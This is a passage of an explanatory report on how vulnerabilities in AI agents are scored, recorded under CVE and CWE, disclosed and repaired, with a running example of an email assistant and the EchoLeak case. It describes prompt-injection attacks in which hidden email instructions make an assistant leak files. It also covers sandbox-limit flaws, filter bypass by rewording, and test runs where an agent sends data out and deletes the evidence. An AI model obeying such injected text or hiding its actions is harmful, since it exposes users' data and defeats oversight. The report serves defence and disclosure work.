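| Identity | Fixed | Limited changes, such as one identity per tool | Takes on other roles freely | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Works in a complex group | 0 |
| Self-modification | None | Changes its own prompts or settings | Changes tools or control flow, or writes and runs code | 0 |

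The assistant's factor sum is 5.5 out of 10. The analyst then calculates an uplift, which is a share of the distance between the CVSS score and 10:

**uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier**

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The first two values are almost equal because prompt injections are often written in plain language, so an attacker can use a published demonstration with little extra work. OWASP adds that attackers' own AI agents can turn a description of a flaw into a working attack.

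The final score also depends on the company's defences:

**AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor**

The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong. A mitigation counts as strong only if it works reliably under real conditions and has been validated. The default is 1.00, since defences for agents are often incomplete or easy to bypass.

The company's testers have made the leak happen, so the threat multiplier is 0.97. The uplift is 3 × 0.55 × 0.97 = 1.60, which brings the score to 8.6. Partial mitigation reduces it to 7.1, which is still High, and strong mitigation to 5.8, which is Medium.

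Several of the half marks are debatable. For example, the harness permits every call the model makes, so an analyst could reasonably judge the guardrails weak and give non-determinism a 1. The unmitigated score would be 9.3 if all five half marks became 1, and 7.9 if they all became 0. Two careful analysts could therefore disagree on whether the severity is High or Critical.

Non-determinism is a strange factor because unpredictable behaviour always raises the score, even if it makes the attack fail most of the time. OWASP says analysts should think about agents' flaws in terms of probability, but neither equation includes the attack success rate.

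### How the formula compresses severity

OWASP works through ten scenarios, one for each of its core risks, with no mitigation and a threat multiplier of 0.97.

| Scenario | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes over the agent that directs the others | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Injected instructions misuse code-generation tools | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Compromised open-source library | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
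| Agent keeps administrator credentials from an old session | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Deepfake used to extort a chief executive | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Malicious message causes errors in other agents | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| False data fed to a water-treatment agent | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Insider poisons a public-relations agent's database | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Missing or incorrect logs | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
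| Gradual manipulation of an assistant's goal | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The CVSS scores cover all four severity bands, but seven of the AIVSS scores are Critical and three are High. The uplift mainly pushes scores towards the top of the scale, and the gap between the highest and lowest shrinks from 7.3 points to 2.9. OWASP says the uplift can significantly change the ranking, but here only the deepfake and the malicious message swap places.

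The compression is stronger in more capable agents. This table gives unmitigated scores with the same multiplier:

| CVSS | Factor sum 3 | Factor sum 5.5 | Factor sum 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| 5.0 | 6.5 | 7.7 | 9.4 |
| 8.0 | 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.7 |

At a factor sum of 9, minor and serious flaws are both rated Critical. In the email assistant, any flaw with a CVSS score of 3.5 or more is rated High or Critical, and none can be rated Low without mitigation. Taken literally, the formula gives 5.3 even when the CVSS score is 0, which is the score for a flaw that has no impact on any system.

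If the ten factors describe the whole deployment, every flaw in a given agent gets the same factor sum. If the threat multiplier and mitigation are also the same, AIVSS ranks the flaws in the same order as CVSS, though more of them share a severity band. The extra calculation would not help a company decide what to fix first in one agent. AIVSS would be more useful for comparing the same flaw in two different agents.

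The alternative is to count a factor only if it makes the particular flaw worse. OWASP's instructions can be read either way. The factors in the scoring table describe the agent's characteristics, but the worked examples often score a factor 0 because it is irrelevant to the scenario. For instance, language scores 0 for the compromised library because the attack doesn't involve natural language.

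The choice of reading affects the score for the search tool's missing permission check. If its CVSS score were also 7.0, the deployment reading would give it 8.6, the same score as the leak. On the narrower reading, an analyst might count only tools, opacity and identity, at 0.5 each, and get 7.4. The narrower reading seems better because it separates flaws that an agent makes worse from flaws that would be just as bad in any program.

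OWASP's scoring system leaves the analyst with difficult judgements. In the gradual goal manipulation scenario, OWASP gives self-modification a full mark because the agent updates its own goal, but a full mark in the scoring table is for changing tools, control flow or code. A half mark would lower the final score from 7.1 to 6.7, moving the flaw from High to Medium.

The formula can also count the same ability twice. OWASP tells analysts to include every system that a compromised agent can reach when they set the CVSS metrics for subsequent systems. The tools and multi-agent factors then raise the score for much the same reach. The effect is small when the CVSS score is near 10, because the score can rise little further, but larger for flaws in the middle of the scale.

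### What mitigation does to the score

OWASP describes the CVSS score as a "baseline risk floor", but the mitigation factor can take the final score below it. The email assistant's leak has a CVSS score of 7.0 but a final score of 5.8 with strong mitigation. Strong mitigation multiplies the score by 0.67, so the maximum is 6.7 and no strongly mitigated flaw can be rated High. The takeover of the directing agent would drop from 10.0 to 6.7 and rank below the gradual goal manipulation if that flaw had no mitigation.

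It is reasonable to give a well-defended flaw a lower score, but harder to justify the same 33 per cent reduction for every flaw and every strong defence. OWASP set the multiplier of 0.67 by consensus, describes it as provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work. Until then, a company should report the unmitigated score alongside the final one, so that readers can see how severe the flaw would be if the defence failed.

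Analysts can also account for the same control in different parts of the score. Suppose the company requires employees to approve email to outside addresses. One analyst could lower autonomy from 1 to 0.5, which reduces the score from 8.6 to 8.5. Another could leave autonomy at 1 and count the approval step as a partial mitigation, which gives 7.1, or a strong one, which gives 5.8. A third could lower autonomy and also count the approval step as a mitigation.

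This also complicates OWASP's advice about large uplifts. When a low CVSS score becomes a high AIVSS score, OWASP advises the company to restrict the agent, for instance by limiting its tools or shortening its memory, on the grounds that patching the technical flaw won't lower the score much. This is good advice for prompt injection, which no patch removes, but odd for an ordinary bug, because removing the bug leaves nothing to score. Restricting the agent also barely changes the factor part of the formula, as the approval step shows.

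### How to read an AIVSS score

OWASP answers some of these objections by calling the scores ordinal. They rank flaws by severity, but going from 5.0 to 6.0 may not represent the same increase in severity as going from 9.0 to 10.0. Analysts should not average the scores, and they should treat two scores in the same band as equal.

That rule keeps people from reading too much into decimals, but it makes the compression worse. Seven of the ten worked scenarios become equally urgent, although their CVSS scores range from 6.9 to 9.4. OWASP also treats the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningful because it crosses a boundary, but changing one factor by half a mark can move a score across it. A team could reduce both problems by recording the CVSS score and the ten factor marks next to the final score.

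Scores from different versions are not comparable. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, scored 48 threats to a Google protocol for payments by AI agents using AIVSS 0.5, which averaged the two parts:

**AIVSS 0.5 = (CVSS + factor sum) / 2 × threat multiplier × mitigation factor**

In one threat, malicious text in a product catalogue, for example, misleads a shopping agent before the user authorises a payment. With a CVSS score of 8.3 and a factor sum of 6.5, it scored 7.2. The same numbers give 9.4 in version 0.8. For another threat, the reuse of a payment authorisation by a single agent, the score would rise from 6.3 to 9.3, from Medium to Critical. (One of the ten factors changed between versions, so this comparison assumes that its replacement would get the same mark.)

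The older formula had the opposite fault, since a modest factor sum could give a serious flaw a lower score than CVSS did. But Aviv and colleagues applied the factors more carefully than the official examples do. They counted non-determinism only if a model's decision helped the attack succeed, and self-modification only if the agent could change its own code, prompt, policy or configuration while running. They also scored each threat separately for each arrangement of agents. When several agents could reuse the payment authorisation at once, the multi-agent factor rose from 0 to 1 and the score from 6.3 to 6.7.

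### The work of keeping scores current

OWASP recommends scoring a vulnerability again whenever the agent's architecture changes materially, such as when it gets a new tool or model. Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, doubts that companies can keep up. He counted 555 stable releases of OpenAI's Codex and 165 of Claude Code between January and mid-July 2026, compared with 115 of the Chrome browser. Even if only 3 per cent of the Codex releases required a new assessment, a company would have to score each vulnerability at least 15 times in about six months.

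The 3 per cent figure is an assumption, and Westcott's employer, Spektion, sells a rival approach based on monitoring software as it runs. A company can also save work by storing the factor marks and checking only those that a release might affect. His point about knowledge is stronger. The analyst needs both the developer's understanding of the agent's design and the user company's knowledge of the agent's data and permissions. A company that buys its email assistant may be unable to judge how traceable the model's decisions are.

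Anyone can work out a CVSS score for an unpublished flaw, so Westcott also overstates the requirements of AIVSS in saying that it needs a published CVE to start from. For example, OWASP's ten scenarios are hypothetical, and Aviv and colleagues scored threats to a protocol with no complete public deployment. But without a published CVE, the company's own analysts would have to choose the CVSS values, and few have experience of doing so for a flaw in a model's behaviour.

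### SSVC and decision trees

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of calculating a score. The analyst answers a few questions, and the answers lead to a recommended action. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) credits the method to Carnegie Mellon University and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) dates it to 2019, with a revision in 2021.

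*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) explains that the revised method has separate trees for suppliers, operators and coordinators. This suits agents well because suppliers and operators can both be right to reach different decisions about the same flaw. For the email assistant, the model's supplier would have to retrain the model, while the company using the assistant only needs to restrict outgoing mail.

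*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) describes the tree that CISA made for US governments and critical infrastructure. Its four questions also work for an ordinary company:

| Question | Possible answers | The leak from the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone exploited the flaw? | No, proof of concept, active attacks | Proof of concept |
| Can an attacker automate the attack? | No, yes | Yes |
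| How much control or information does the attacker get? | Partial, total | Partial |
| How badly would it affect the organisation's mission and people's well-being? | Low, medium, high | Medium or high |

The tree has four outcomes. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means also watching it closely for changes. "Attend" means involving managers and fixing it sooner than usual, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible. The result is Track if the company considers the effect of the leak medium, and Attend if it considers the effect high. Once somebody carries out a real attack on the assistant, Track becomes Attend and Attend becomes Act.

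One judgement can also change the outcome in SSVC, but anyone reading the record can see which one. AIVSS combines ten marks and two multipliers into a single number, which hides the effect of each. SSVC is weak for agents because it has no question about autonomy or memory, so the analyst has to consider them under the effect on the organisation. An analyst who forgets the agent's saved notes will get the wrong answer from either system.

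*Vulnerability Management Chaining* objects that people have to assess each flaw by hand, which is impractical for organisations with thousands of them. This matters less for a company with a handful of agents, which has far fewer agent-specific flaws. The usual automated alternative is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within 30 days. But it covers only flaws with a CVE identifier, so it provides no estimate for a flaw in one company's assistant.

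OWASP is working on an SSVC method for agents, to be used together with AIVSS. In the meantime, the company could add two questions of its own to the SSVC decision tree. The first is whether the agent can complete the harmful action without approval, and the answer would be yes for the leak. The second is whether the effect lasts after the session ends, and the answer would be yes for the false note.

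### Evidence for the scores

A useful severity score has to be repeatable, so that different analysts get similar results, and reflect how much harm a flaw can do. There is little evidence on either point for agents. Aviv and colleagues used eight raters to test whether independent experts would reproduce their severity bands. The study covered one payment protocol and used the older formula, so even perfect agreement would not validate version 0.8. It also couldn't show that flaws in the High band do more damage than those in the Medium band.

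*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applied CVSS, SSVC and two other schemes to 56 attacks on language models. Scoring the attacks by hand would have taken a lot of expert time, so the researchers had three language models choose the values and then averaged them. An average from three models can look more reliable than it is, particularly if the models all misinterpret an attack in the same way.

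Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, has drafted a scale for rating techniques that get a model past its safeguards. The scale focuses on what an attacker could do with the model in a cyberattack, so it would not help much in scoring a leak from an office assistant. The draft is open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the group advises against relying on it before then.

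Another option is to grade what the agent does during a test. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) presents a scale that starts at L0, where the agent does only what the user asked or refuses the attacker's instruction. At L6, the agent takes a series of increasingly harmful steps, such as sending data to an outside address and then deleting the sent message. A program reads the log of each run and assigns a level based on the agent's worst action, or a higher level if the agent took such a series of steps.

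On AgentDojo, this revealed that an agent still leaked data across a boundary it should have respected, even though its defence had an attack success rate of zero. A panel of leading AI models mostly ranked the runs in the same order as the program, but the models all tended to miss escalating steps. The email assistant's testers could use the scale to distinguish a run in which the model only searched for the salary file from one in which it sent the file and hid the evidence. The scale can't grade an attack that nobody has tried, so it would complement a CVSS score rather than replace it.

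## Recording and disclosing a vulnerability

If a company builds an email assistant for its own staff, an internal record of the leak may be enough. If a supplier sells the same assistant to hundreds of companies, each customer has to find out that the flaw exists, whether its copy has it and what to do about it. CVE identifiers help with this. The CVE Program's current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, advise against assigning one to a flaw in a product that was never publicly available.

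### From a private report to a public record

If the company bought its assistant from a supplier, the company's tester reports the flaw to the supplier privately, so that attackers don't learn of it before a fix exists. The CVE Program requires no particular disclosure policy, so the tester and the supplier have to agree on how long to keep the flaw secret. If they can't, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can help.

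An organisation called a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) assigns the CVE identifier. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports more than 530 CNAs. Many are software suppliers, and others are open-source projects, research groups or government response teams. The CNA whose remit best fits the product gets the first opportunity to assign the identifier, and this CNA is often the product's supplier.

If a flaw is already public and the supplier refuses to assign it an identifier, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a body that oversees CNAs (a "Root") must decide whether it is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root must get another CNA to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. MITRE fills this role for part of the programme. It usually assigns identifiers when a supplier has no CNA or after a valid dispute (MITRE, 2026).

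If the flaw is still secret and the supplier denies that it is a vulnerability, the tester has to go through a separate dispute procedure. A tester who expects a long argument therefore has a reason to publish early, even though that exposes the supplier's other customers.

Once the flaw is public, the CNA should publish the CVE record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. The record must link to at least one other public source, such as the supplier's advisory (its public notice about the flaw). A supplier that is a CNA must let people read its advisories without logging in.

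These deadlines depend on someone being able to check a report quickly. At a July forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery held by the CVE Program (2026), speakers described a rush of AI-generated reports, many of them duplicates or false positives, and suppliers too overloaded to check them in time. AI tools also find flaws in abandoned projects, where it is unclear who should assign the identifier.

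The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial in which leading AI companies assign identifiers to flaws they discover. The companies must have a person validate each finding, provide reproducible evidence and suggest a fix where feasible. They can't assign an identifier if the supplier is a CNA, and for other suppliers they must wait 72 hours before assigning one. The pilot should help with the large number of ordinary bugs, but it doesn't settle which kinds of agent behaviour deserve an identifier.

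### What the record contains

The table applies the main parts of a CVE record to the assistant.

| Part | Requirement | The leak from the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Product | At least one product that the flaw affects or may affect | The supplier's assistant |
| Fixed versions | Recommended | The first release that checks outgoing mail |
| Type or cause | Required, preferably as a CWE entry | Prompt injection, an unchecked model output, or both |
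| Description | Required, in English | A stranger's email can make the assistant send out files |
| Public reference | Required | The supplier's advisory |
| Hosting tag | Required if every affected product runs only as a hosted service | Depends on how the supplier delivers the assistant |

A CVE record doesn't have to include a severity score or instructions for users. CNAs often add a score, and users usually get their instructions from the advisory. CISA also adds answers to some of the SSVC questions.

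*CWE-1427*, from the Luxembourg incident response centre CIRCL, reproduces two vulnerability records that differ greatly in quality. One, for the open-source agent DeepSeek-Reasonix, names the function with the flaw, links to the patch and advises users to upgrade to version 2.53.0. But its list of affected versions begins at 2.0, although the original report was about version 1.17.8, so a scanner that relies on the list could miss the version in which the reporter found the flaw.

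The other record describes a prompt injection that reveals the hidden instructions of a chat assistant in REMS, a monitoring product. The flaw became public on 20 September 2026, but the CVE record didn't appear until 11 November. It lists no fixed version, so customers can't learn from it how to solve the problem.

Version numbers are also unreliable when a supplier can replace the model without changing the harness. The rules allow a record to identify a product by dates and components as well as versions, so a supplier could give the dates when a particular model was in use for customers to compare with their inventories.

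### CWE entries for prompt injection and other AI weaknesses

The CWE entry in a record tells developers what kind of mistake to look for in their own products. In April 2026 MITRE collected 17 entries relevant to AI. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* lists four that are specific to AI:

| Entry | Weakness | Example in the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1427 | The product builds prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to separate outside input from the developer's instructions | A stranger's email enters the prompt and the model obeys it |
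| CWE-1426 | The product doesn't properly check what a generative model produces | The harness sends any email the model requests |
| CWE-1434 | The model's settings cause too many wrong or unexpected outputs | A setting makes the model's choices too random |
| CWE-1039 | An automated recognition system mishandles deliberately altered input | The model misreads an altered image in an attachment |

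The other 13 are ordinary software weaknesses. The search tool's missing permission check is a case of CWE-862, "Missing Authorization".

Both CWE-1427 and CWE-1426 seem to fit the leak, and a CVE record may list more than one type. CWE-1426 is probably more useful for fixing it, because it points to the missing check on outgoing mail.

CWE-1427 may not cover indirect prompt injection, the most typical attack on agents. MITRE gives "prompt injection" as another term for attacks on this weakness, but warns that a different entry might be needed when the prompt includes third-party material that the product should not have trusted, and names indirect prompt injection as an example. The DeepSeek-Reasonix record also lists CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data mixed in with trusted data.

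The advice in CWE-1427 also suits some products better than others. MITRE rates cleaning up user input as highly effective. In one of its examples, a program compares two CWE entries, and the developer stops the attack by accepting only text formatted as a CWE number. An email assistant can't restrict its input this way because people write emails in ordinary language.

MITRE acknowledges that common attacks on AI are still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses that make them possible. CWE 5.0, released on 28 October, lets an entry specify stages of AI development and record an overlap with another entry (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026). These additions may help, but the warning about indirect injection remains. By mid-November CIRCL listed only 29 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, far too few to measure how common prompt injection is, since analysts often file it elsewhere, as Microsoft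 did with EchoLeak.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's documents and messages. An outside attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later used Copilot normally, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and disclose confidential material to the attacker. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

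TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Copilot could access emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats, SharePoint documents and other business data. Copilot had permission to read this material on the employee's behalf. The flaw was that a stranger's text could influence what Copilot did with the material. Researchers at Aim Security, who found the flaw, called it an "LLM Scope Violation".

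Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers in May 2025, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June, and the identifier CVE-2025-32711 entered public databases the same day. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports no evidence of malicious use.

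Microsoft is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), so it could assign the identifier for a flaw in its own product. The record in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* has the tag for products that exist only as hosted services. Microsoft filed the flaw under CWE-74, a general entry for injection, although CWE-1427, which covers prompt injection, had been available since November 2024. A search for AI flaws under CWE-1427 will therefore miss one of the best-known examples.

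EchoLeak also received two quite different scores under CVSS 3.1, an older version of the standard:

| | Published score | NVD's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Harm beyond the vulnerable component | Yes | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| Score | 9.3 (Critical) | 7.5 (High) |

Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) lists the values behind the 9.3 score, and CVEFeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists those that NVD's analysts chose in July, which gave 7.5. Most of the gap comes from the first row, since changing only that value would raise the 7.5 to 8.6. To choose it, the analysts had to decide whether Copilot and the data it reads are one system, the same question that makes the email assistant hard to score. Both sets of values also record that the attack needed no user interaction. Under CVSS 4.0, an analyst might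 choose "Passive" instead, because an employee had to use Copilot for the attack to work.

EchoLeak fitted the CVE system because one supplier controlled the product, accepted that the flaw was real and could fix it for everyone at once. But customers couldn't do much with the CVE record, because its entry for Copilot had no version number to check and nobody outside Microsoft could test the old service after the fix. The record at least gave customers a name to use when asking Microsoft whether anyone had taken their data.

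### Which agent flaws fit CVE

A CNA is not allowed to refuse an identifier only because a product uses AI. Defects in a harness usually qualify for one, and Help Net Security mentions several. In the coding tool Cursor, an attacker could corrupt the agent's environment so that commands on an approved list did something harmful (CVE-2026-22708). In OpenAI's Codex CLI, the agent's output could change the limits of its sandbox, the restricted area in which it runs code (CVE-2025-59532). A flaw in software that connects agents through MCP let attackers run code remotely and had a CVSS score of 9.6 (CVE-2025-6514). Developers could fix each of these defects by changing the code and releasing a new version.

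#### Behaviour that appears only in some runs

The rules require a CNA to have "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability but set no minimum attack success rate, so an attack that works one time in twenty can qualify. The supplier is still likely to try it a few times, fail to reproduce it and close the report. MITRE advises running the same test several times and repeating it whenever the model changes. A report that lists 200 attempts, ten successes, the model version and the date is much harder to dismiss than one screenshot. A CVE record has no required field for a success rate, so the supplier would have to put it in the description or the advisory.

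#### Flaws shared by products that use the same model

If 20 suppliers build email assistants on one model, the same malicious email might work against all of them, and the assistants could need one identifier or 20. CNAs must assign a single identifier when products are vulnerable because they share code. When each product uses another product's functionality, the number of identifiers depends on whether there is a secure way to use that functionality. If there is, each vulnerable product gets its own identifier; otherwise, they share one. A CNA that is unsure should assign separate identifiers.

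An assistant can use the model more safely by checking outgoing mail, so each of the 20 products would probably get its own identifier. The programme's AI working group leans the same way. According to the October minutes in CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the group presented a draft guide on when AI flaws should get identifiers and emphasised that most problems arise in applications rather than in the models. NVIDIA states this view more bluntly in the title of *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. Opinion had been less settled in January 2025, when a survey about AI-related vulnerabilities produced "surprisingly mixed results", according to minutes from the CVE Program (2025).

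Assigning identifiers to applications makes sense for customers, who need to know which product to update, but it can hide a common cause. Suppose 20 assistants use the same model, and its supplier releases a new version that is easier to hijack. All 20 become more vulnerable, even though their own code hasn't changed. Unless each record names the model, a company with another assistant that uses the model won't know to test it.

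#### Behaviour that the supplier calls intended

The CVE definition of a vulnerability includes violations of an implicit security policy, so an assistant's behavior can qualify even if no written rule forbids it. A supplier might still deny that a vulnerability exists because the assistant is supposed to read email, search files and send messages without asking. Under the CVE rules, other CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should normally agree when a supplier accepts that a vulnerability exists, but a denial doesn't carry the same weight.

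A CNA should treat a default setting that allows direct exploitation as a vulnerability, but it may decide otherwise if the default is consistently well documented and widely known. A risky setting that an authorised user knowingly chose should not count as a vulnerability. A supplier could therefore strengthen its case against an identifier by documenting that the assistant sends mail without approval, even if few customers read the warning. If the CNA can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort, it should assign an identifier.

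Getting around an "inherently imperfect" defence, such as a filter that screens out malicious prompts, should not normally count as a vulnerability unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw. If an attacker rewords an email so that it passes the filter and the assistant then leaks a file, the filter's failure probably won't get an identifier, but the leak might still deserve one. The tester should therefore report both that the email got through and what the assistant did with the file.

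When the two sides still disagree, the CNA can publish the record with a "disputed" tag and an explanation. At the October meeting, board members discussed whether a panel should make the final decision in such disputes. Others preferred to keep both views in the record and let users decide. Keeping both views seems better for agents, since the same behaviour can be harmless in one company and dangerous in another.

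#### Hosted services and malicious packages

Suppliers of hosted services have more freedom to stay silent. They should disclose a flaw that could cause significant harm or that requires other people to act or assess their risk, but this is only a recommendation. A supplier that repairs its servers and considers the risk small can leave its customers without a record of the flaw. That may be reasonable for a minor bug, but it is less reasonable for a flaw that let outsiders read company files, because customers may need to work out what was at risk before the repair.

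General-purpose malicious code never counts as a vulnerability, but a product that someone modified to make it malicious may count as one. The backdoored LiteLLM releases fit the second description. The email tool postmark-mcp is harder to classify because its own publisher added the backdoor.

#### One vulnerability or two

CNAs should assign separate identifiers to flaws that developers can fix independently. If a CNA is unsure whether they can, it should assign only one. The leaked file and the false note would therefore probably get two identifiers. If a supplier could fix both only by changing how the harness handles incoming email, one identifier would be enough.

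### What advisory counts measure

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, published in June 2026, counts security advisories for popular agent projects. VPNCentral describes the data as a snapshot of 53 GitHub repositories in April. Help Net Security lists the five with the most advisories:

| Project | Advisories |
|---|---|
| n8n | 57 |
| Claude Code | 22 |
| AutoGPT | 15 |
| Dify | 13 |
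| Roo-Code | 11 |

A project's advisory count depends on more than how secure it is. A popular project attracts more researchers, and a project that invites reports and publishes every fix will have more advisories than one that repairs flaws quietly. A project with no advisories could be very secure, or nobody may have looked for vulnerabilities in it. The projects also differ in what they do. n8n is a general workflow platform, so some of its advisories may concern code that runs without a model.

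The choice of projects also matters. *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks* (Ristig and Hill, 2026) reports that OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer, had published more than 255 GitHub advisories. That is more than twice as many as the five projects above combined, yet OpenClaw isn't among them. Either the survey didn't track it or most of its advisories came after the snapshot.

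Many of OpenClaw's flaws also had no CVE identifier, because researchers disclosed them faster than CNAs could assign identifiers. Ristig and Hill, who work at IBM, point out that many security tools depend on CVE identifiers. A company that runs OpenClaw could therefore see an almost empty list of known flaws while GitHub lists hundreds. The company should follow the project's advisories as well as its CVE feed.

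A company comparing agents would learn more from how each supplier handles vulnerability reports, including how long repairs take, whether advisories name the fixed version and whether the same type of flaw recurs. At the CVE forum, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that CVE is a naming system and that its growth partly reflects more organisations reporting flaws. He preferred to measure exploitation and repair.

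OWASP also publishes a quarterly round-up of exploits. For April to June 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project selected six cases involving AI integrations, coding tools and browser agents. The next edition matches each entry to OWASP's two Top 10 lists and gives a CVE identifier where one exists. The round-ups can't measure trends because editors choose the cases, but a company's testers can use them to find attacks they should try.

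### Reporting flaws outside CVE

Some problems, such as a model's tendency to follow instructions in tool descriptions, have no affected version and no patch. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* argues that without common identifiers, researchers describe the same problem differently, and defenders take longer to detect and fix it. Zafran sells vulnerability management and so has a commercial interest in this argument, but the overlapping OWASP categories show that the difficulty is real. The AVID database already accepts results that fit CVE poorly, such as those from the scan of gpt-oss-20b for prompt injection.

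RootShell's *Modernizing Vulnerability Sharing for AI Threats* (2026) describes a larger scheme, the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center that Palo Alto Networks proposed on 15 January. Several industries have such centres, where members exchange information about threats. A centre for AI could warn members about an attack before anyone has decided which product is at fault. But if it shared warnings only with members, small companies and independent researchers might not see them.

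Either kind of database would need details that a CVE record doesn't require. For a flaw in a model's behaviour, these include the number of attempts and successes, the model version and date, the tools available to the agent and what the user had asked it to do. Without these details, another team couldn't tell whether it had found the same flaw or whether a later model had improved.

### Legal reporting duties

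Publishing a CVE record is voluntary for most suppliers, but some reports to authorities are compulsory. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices sold in the EU. Under the text adopted in 2024, its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, while most of its other requirements start in December 2027.

A manufacturer must report a vulnerability in its product once it has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. It must also report severe incidents that affect the product's security. An early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

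The Act has no separate category for AI agents, so the duty depends on how the supplier delivers the agent. The Act covers a coding agent that customers install, as it does other software. An assistant offered only as a website may fall outside the Act, although the Act does cover remote processing that an installed product needs to work. A company that builds an assistant only for its own staff hasn't put a product on the market, so the duty doesn't apply.

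A researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger the duty to report an exploited vulnerability. EchoLeak would not have triggered it either, if Microsoft was right that nobody had used the flaw maliciously. The requirement of malicious use is hard to apply to agents, because a successful prompt injection can leave logs that look like an employee's normal work. A supplier with poor logs might never find the evidence that would oblige it to report.

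The company that uses an agent may have its own reporting duties. Help Net Security lists a four-hour window for reporting major incidents under DORA, the EU's rules for financial firms, and a 24-hour early warning under NIS2, which covers important sectors such as energy and health. New York and California have separate deadlines for developers of frontier models. A bank whose assistant leaks customer files could therefore have to notify its regulator before the supplier has reproduced the attack or decided whether to request a CVE identifier.

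## Repairing a vulnerability and retesting the agent

Once the company or its supplier has confirmed the leak of the salary file, someone has to decide where to fix it. The only obvious place to fix the SQL injection in the online shop was the line of code that built the query. The email assistant's leak passes through the harness, the model, two tools and the employee's credentials, and changing any of them might stop it.

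| Place of repair | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost in usefulness | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness code | A defect, such as a missing permission check | The model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions | Usually little | Whoever maintains the harness |
| The agent's authority | Access and actions that the task doesn't need | Misuse of the access that remains | More interruptions, fewer automatic tasks | Mostly the company that uses the agent |
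| Flow of untrusted data | An outsider's power to add new actions | False content inside actions the user asked for | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads | Whoever can redesign the harness |
| Model and filters | Many known attacks | Attacks written to get past the defence | Harmless messages blocked, legitimate tasks refused | The model's supplier, or anyone who can add a filter |
| Stored state | False notes and exposed credentials | The flaw that let the attacker in | Lost notes and interrupted service | The company that runs the agent |

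Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, list the documented limits of four common mitigations for prompt injection and unsafe tool use:

| Mitigation | How it helps | Documented limit |
|---|---|---|
| Input filtering | Blocks recognisable injections before the agent acts | Misses instructions that look harmless or sit inside images |
| Scoped credentials and least privilege | Limits what a hijacked agent can reach | Doesn't stop harmful actions within the permitted scope |
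| Monitoring and red teaming | Detects unsafe behaviour through logs, audits and test attacks | Often detects it too late, and can miss failures that spread across tools |
| Intent-bound delegation | Uses cryptography to tie each action to an authenticated request | Depends on a correct statement of the request, and doesn't fully handle corrupted context |

### Repairs in the harness

An ordinary bug in the harness is the easiest to repair. If the search tool skips a permission check, a programmer adds the check, and an attacker can't get around it with any wording in an email.

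The harness is also a good place to contain the model's mistakes. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises organisations to enforce security with fixed rules outside the model instead of relying on prompts or the model's reasoning, because an injection can override an instruction in the prompt. By this standard, a harness rule that blocks payroll files from being attached to outside mail is a repair, but adding "never send salary files to strangers" to the assistant's instructions is not. The rule protects only the files that the company has labelled.

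A sandbox can greatly reduce the risk from agents that run commands. Lazer and colleagues describe an experiment in which more than 75 per cent of malicious commands succeeded without a sandbox, while a container (an isolated environment for running software) blocked nearly all of them. A sandbox would protect the email assistant less, because it has to communicate with the outside world to do its job.

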